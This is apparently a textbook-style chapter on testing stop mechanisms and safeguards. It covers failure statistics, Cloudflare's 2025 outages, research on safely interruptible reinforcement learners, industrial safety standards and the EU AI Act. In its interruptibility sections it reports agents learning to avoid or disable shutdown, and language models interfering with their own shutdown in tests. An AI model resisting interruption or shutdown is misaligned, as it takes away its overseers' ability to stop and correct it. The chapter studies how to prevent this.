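A failure rate per hour suits parts that break at random. A programming error, however, is present from installation and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Engineers can find out how often software or a learned monitor fails by running many trials and counting the failures.

A run of trials without a failure still leaves some doubt. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

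*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

For large *n*, the solution is about:

*p = 3 / n*

Under the statistical *rule of three*, engineers can be 95 per cent confident after 300 trials without a failure that the chance of failure is below 1 per cent, as with Microsoft's detectors in audit mode. After 3,000 failure-free trials, the limit is 0.1 per cent. If the safeguard fails and engineers repair it, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested different software.

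The trials have to be independent and resemble the conditions in which people will rely on the safeguard. Running the same simulation 300 times from the same starting point counts as one trial. If engineers test a robot arm's stop with people walking upright in a bright room, the result doesn't cover someone crawling under the arm in the dark. The rule is weakest against attackers, who search for conditions that nobody tested and may trigger a defence on purpose.

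A single test can reveal some faults if it creates the right conditions. For example, a million files of normal length won't reveal that a program crashes whenever a file is too long, but one overlong file will. Testers therefore also test a safeguard with missing, late, oversized and contradictory inputs, and disconnect its parts to see what happens.

### The limit that crashed Cloudflare

Cloudflare relays visitors' requests to millions of websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, a limit built into one of its filters stopped much of that traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the outage the same day.

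The filter, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a person or a program sent each request. The model bases its estimate on a list of traits called *features*, and Cloudflare sends out a new list every few minutes to keep up with attackers. The software reserves memory for the list in advance, so engineers had capped it at 200 features. The model normally used about 60.

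At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that builds the list then began to return duplicates, and the list grew past 200. The software detected this, but its programmers had not specified what it should do next, so it crashed and visitors received error pages. An older version, still in use for some customers, did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so those who blocked bots also blocked many real people.

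Engineers had updated only part of the database, so every five minutes it produced either a good list or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing. This made staff suspect an attack. Engineers eventually stopped sending new lists and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

Many customers could not log in to the dashboard that controls their settings, because its login page used another Cloudflare service that had also failed. A kill switch behind that login page would have been just as hard to reach. A network-wide failure can also cut Cloudflare's engineers off from the tools they need to repair it, because the company protects its internal tools with its own products, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, which describes the changes the company completed in 2026.

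One test with a list of 201 features would probably have revealed the crash. Cloudflare had sent the list everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike had done with its faulty file. It now releases such files gradually. If Cloudflare's software can't read a new list, it keeps using the old one, and if there isn't one, it lets traffic through without a score.

When a bot filter breaks, it should let traffic through (*fail open*), because a few extra bots usually do less harm than an outage. When a gate that controls whether an agent may delete a database breaks, it should refuse every deletion until somebody repairs it (*fail closed*).

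Less than three weeks later, a kill switch caused another outage. On 5 December, engineers used a switch designed to disable faulty rules to try to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule of this type, which runs a further set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the results of the rules it had not run, and failed. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

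The programming error had been in the code for years, and staff had followed the standard procedure. Earlier successful uses of the switch had not tested this case, so they were no evidence that it would work here. A gradual release would have limited the damage, but a kill switch often has to work everywhere within seconds, so its makers need to test it beforehand on every type of thing it might have to turn off.

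People also need to practise for emergencies. Cloudflare set up backup access to 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 of its staff practised using it in a drill. A company with a refund agent could run a smaller drill by stopping the agent once a month at an unexpected hour. It would learn whether the stop works, whether the person on call answers, and whether the agent leaves any refunds half finished.

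### Systems that learn from being stopped

A stop can work every time and still cause trouble if the primary system learns from it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

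Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't distort what it ends up learning. Such a system should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. In the long run, its own choices must be as good as those of an ideal system that expects no more interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the system's own choice. When somebody presses the stop button, the system follows a preset behaviour, such as standing still, with probability *θ*, and otherwise carries on. *θ* must start below 1, because a robot that always stopped in the rain could never learn what carrying boxes in the rain is worth. *θ* must then approach 1 as training continues.

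This means that the button doesn't always work during training. One schedule that satisfies their proof is:

*θ = 1 − c / log t*

Here *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is a constant of at most 1. If *c* is 1, the robot still ignores about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps, a higher failure rate than that of the single stop that staff test once a year. Designers can choose a much smaller *c*, but the robot then explores more slowly wherever people often interrupt it.

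Whether a system is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Two standard methods of reinforcement learning, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target. In both formulas, *r* is the immediate reward and *γ* is a factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

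*Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)*

*Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)*

Suppose the robot has just gone outside. Carrying a box is worth 1, but half the time the button forces the robot to stand still, which is worth 0. If we ignore *γ*, Q-learning's target is always 1, because carrying a box remains the best next action even when the button prevents it. Q-learning therefore gives going outside a higher value than sorting boxes. Sarsa's target is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, so its estimate for going outside settles around 0.5 and the robot stays inside.

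Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible, given enough exploration. With the change, Sarsa calculates the target after an interruption from an action the robot would have chosen itself, instead of the one forced by the button.

The result for Q-learning holds only if the system records the interruption as a change in its own action. If a person picks up the robot while it is trying to carry a box, the robot records that carrying boxes sometimes brings no reward, and this distorts what it learns, even with Q-learning.

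Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right reward. People often press a stop button because the system is pursuing the wrong thing. A safely interruptible system learns nothing from being stopped, so it will try the same thing again once they release the button, unless somebody corrects the reward.

### When several systems learn together

Making each system safely interruptible is not enough when the systems learn from one another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car gets a reward for speed and a small penalty for driving too close to the other. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never does this when Bob's car is close behind,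 because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, which keeps Adam from braking.

Adam's car still responds to his commands, but he no longer dares to brake, even on snow. Bob's car has learned to avoid the conditions in which a stop occurs, much as traders change their behaviour near the threshold for a trading halt (the magnet effect).

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition because systems that learn together may never settle on a best behaviour. It requires that interruptions not affect how each system updates its estimates, and that every system keep exploring. They prove that Q-learning meets this definition if each system sees what all the others do and learns the value of their combined actions. Bob's car could then tell that the slow driving came from Adam's braking.

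Learning about every combination of actions quickly becomes impractical. With ten cars and five possible actions each, there are almost ten million combinations in every situation. Designers therefore often let each system learn only about its own actions, but an interruption of one system then looks to the others like a change in the world. El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a game in which two players earn a point for choosing the same option. If someone often forces one player to choose the second option, the other learns that the first option earns few points.

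El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by notifying every system whenever anyone interrupts one of them, and removing those steps from the training data. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted experience can itself introduce bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it doesn't in their model, where an interruption can't depend on how the current step turns out.

The method would be hard to use with a large fleet. If people independently interrupt each of 1,000 cars in 1 per cent of steps, only about one step in 23,000 has no interruption anywhere, and the cars would have to discard all the other steps. Cars could probably ignore interruptions on the other side of the city, but the proof doesn't cover that.

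These results don't establish that today's language models will accept being stopped. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to systems that store their estimates in a table and can revisit every situation endlessly. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that adjust behaviour directly, without such a table, can easily be made safe in this sense. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind.

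A language model's training text may also describe shutdown, so the model could take a shutdown into account even if nobody had ever interrupted it. Language models have interfered with their own shutdown in some tests. For now, it is safer to put the stop where the model can't override it, as with the Codex sandbox.

### What standards and the law require

The international standard IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safeguards in industry. It defines four *safety integrity levels*, and each level allows a tenth of the failures that the one below it allows. The table gives the ranges for safeguards that rarely have to act, with the number of clean trials that the rule of three would require to show that a safeguard is within each level's upper limit:

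| Safety integrity level | Average chance of failing when needed | Clean trials required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

By this measure, the single stop with yearly tests reaches level 1, and the pair that shares a tenth of its faults reaches level 2. Engineers normally calculate the chance from fault rates instead of running thousands of trials. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's fuller formulas, which also account for repair time and faults that the equipment detects itself.

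Besides a low enough rate of faults per hour, the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and check software, because an hourly fault rate cannot describe a programming error. A learned monitor is hard to fit into this scheme because nobody wrote down the rules it follows, and engineers would need to repeat the trials whenever they retrained it.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) covers aircraft functions that engineers can't verify by the usual methods, including machine learning. It is meant mainly for drones. Its design is essentially Simplex plus a component that checks incoming data before the other parts use it.

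The standard requires designers to work out the safeguard's *coverage*, the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect a problem and at least one backup can handle it. If a drone's monitor works only in daylight, and its backup can land the drone only in winds below 40 kilometres per hour, the drone may fly only in daylight and in winds below that speed. The assumptions behind a Simplex proof thus become limits on where and when people may use the aircraft.

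Designers must also measure the delay from the sensor's reading to the end of the recovery, and ensure that the system detects and handles failures in the safeguard's parts. How rigorously they must develop those parts depends on a separate safety assessment. ASTM recommends, but does not require, an acceptable rate of false activations, and leaves the figure to the designers. It also advises against using a safeguard to make up for a badly designed primary system. This is sensible because a primary system that constantly needs rescuing gives every hidden fault in the safeguard more chances to cause harm.

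Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These obligations don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards they need before the rules apply.

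Article 14's mention of a safe state means cutting the power may not be enough. A fast system would still need an automatic stop as well as a button.

The article also sets no failure rate and no interval between tests. Other parts of the Act require companies to test high-risk systems before release and monitor them afterwards, but a button that passes a test can still break later. At the fault rate in the earlier example, a button that nobody tests for five years has about a 35 per cent chance of having failed.
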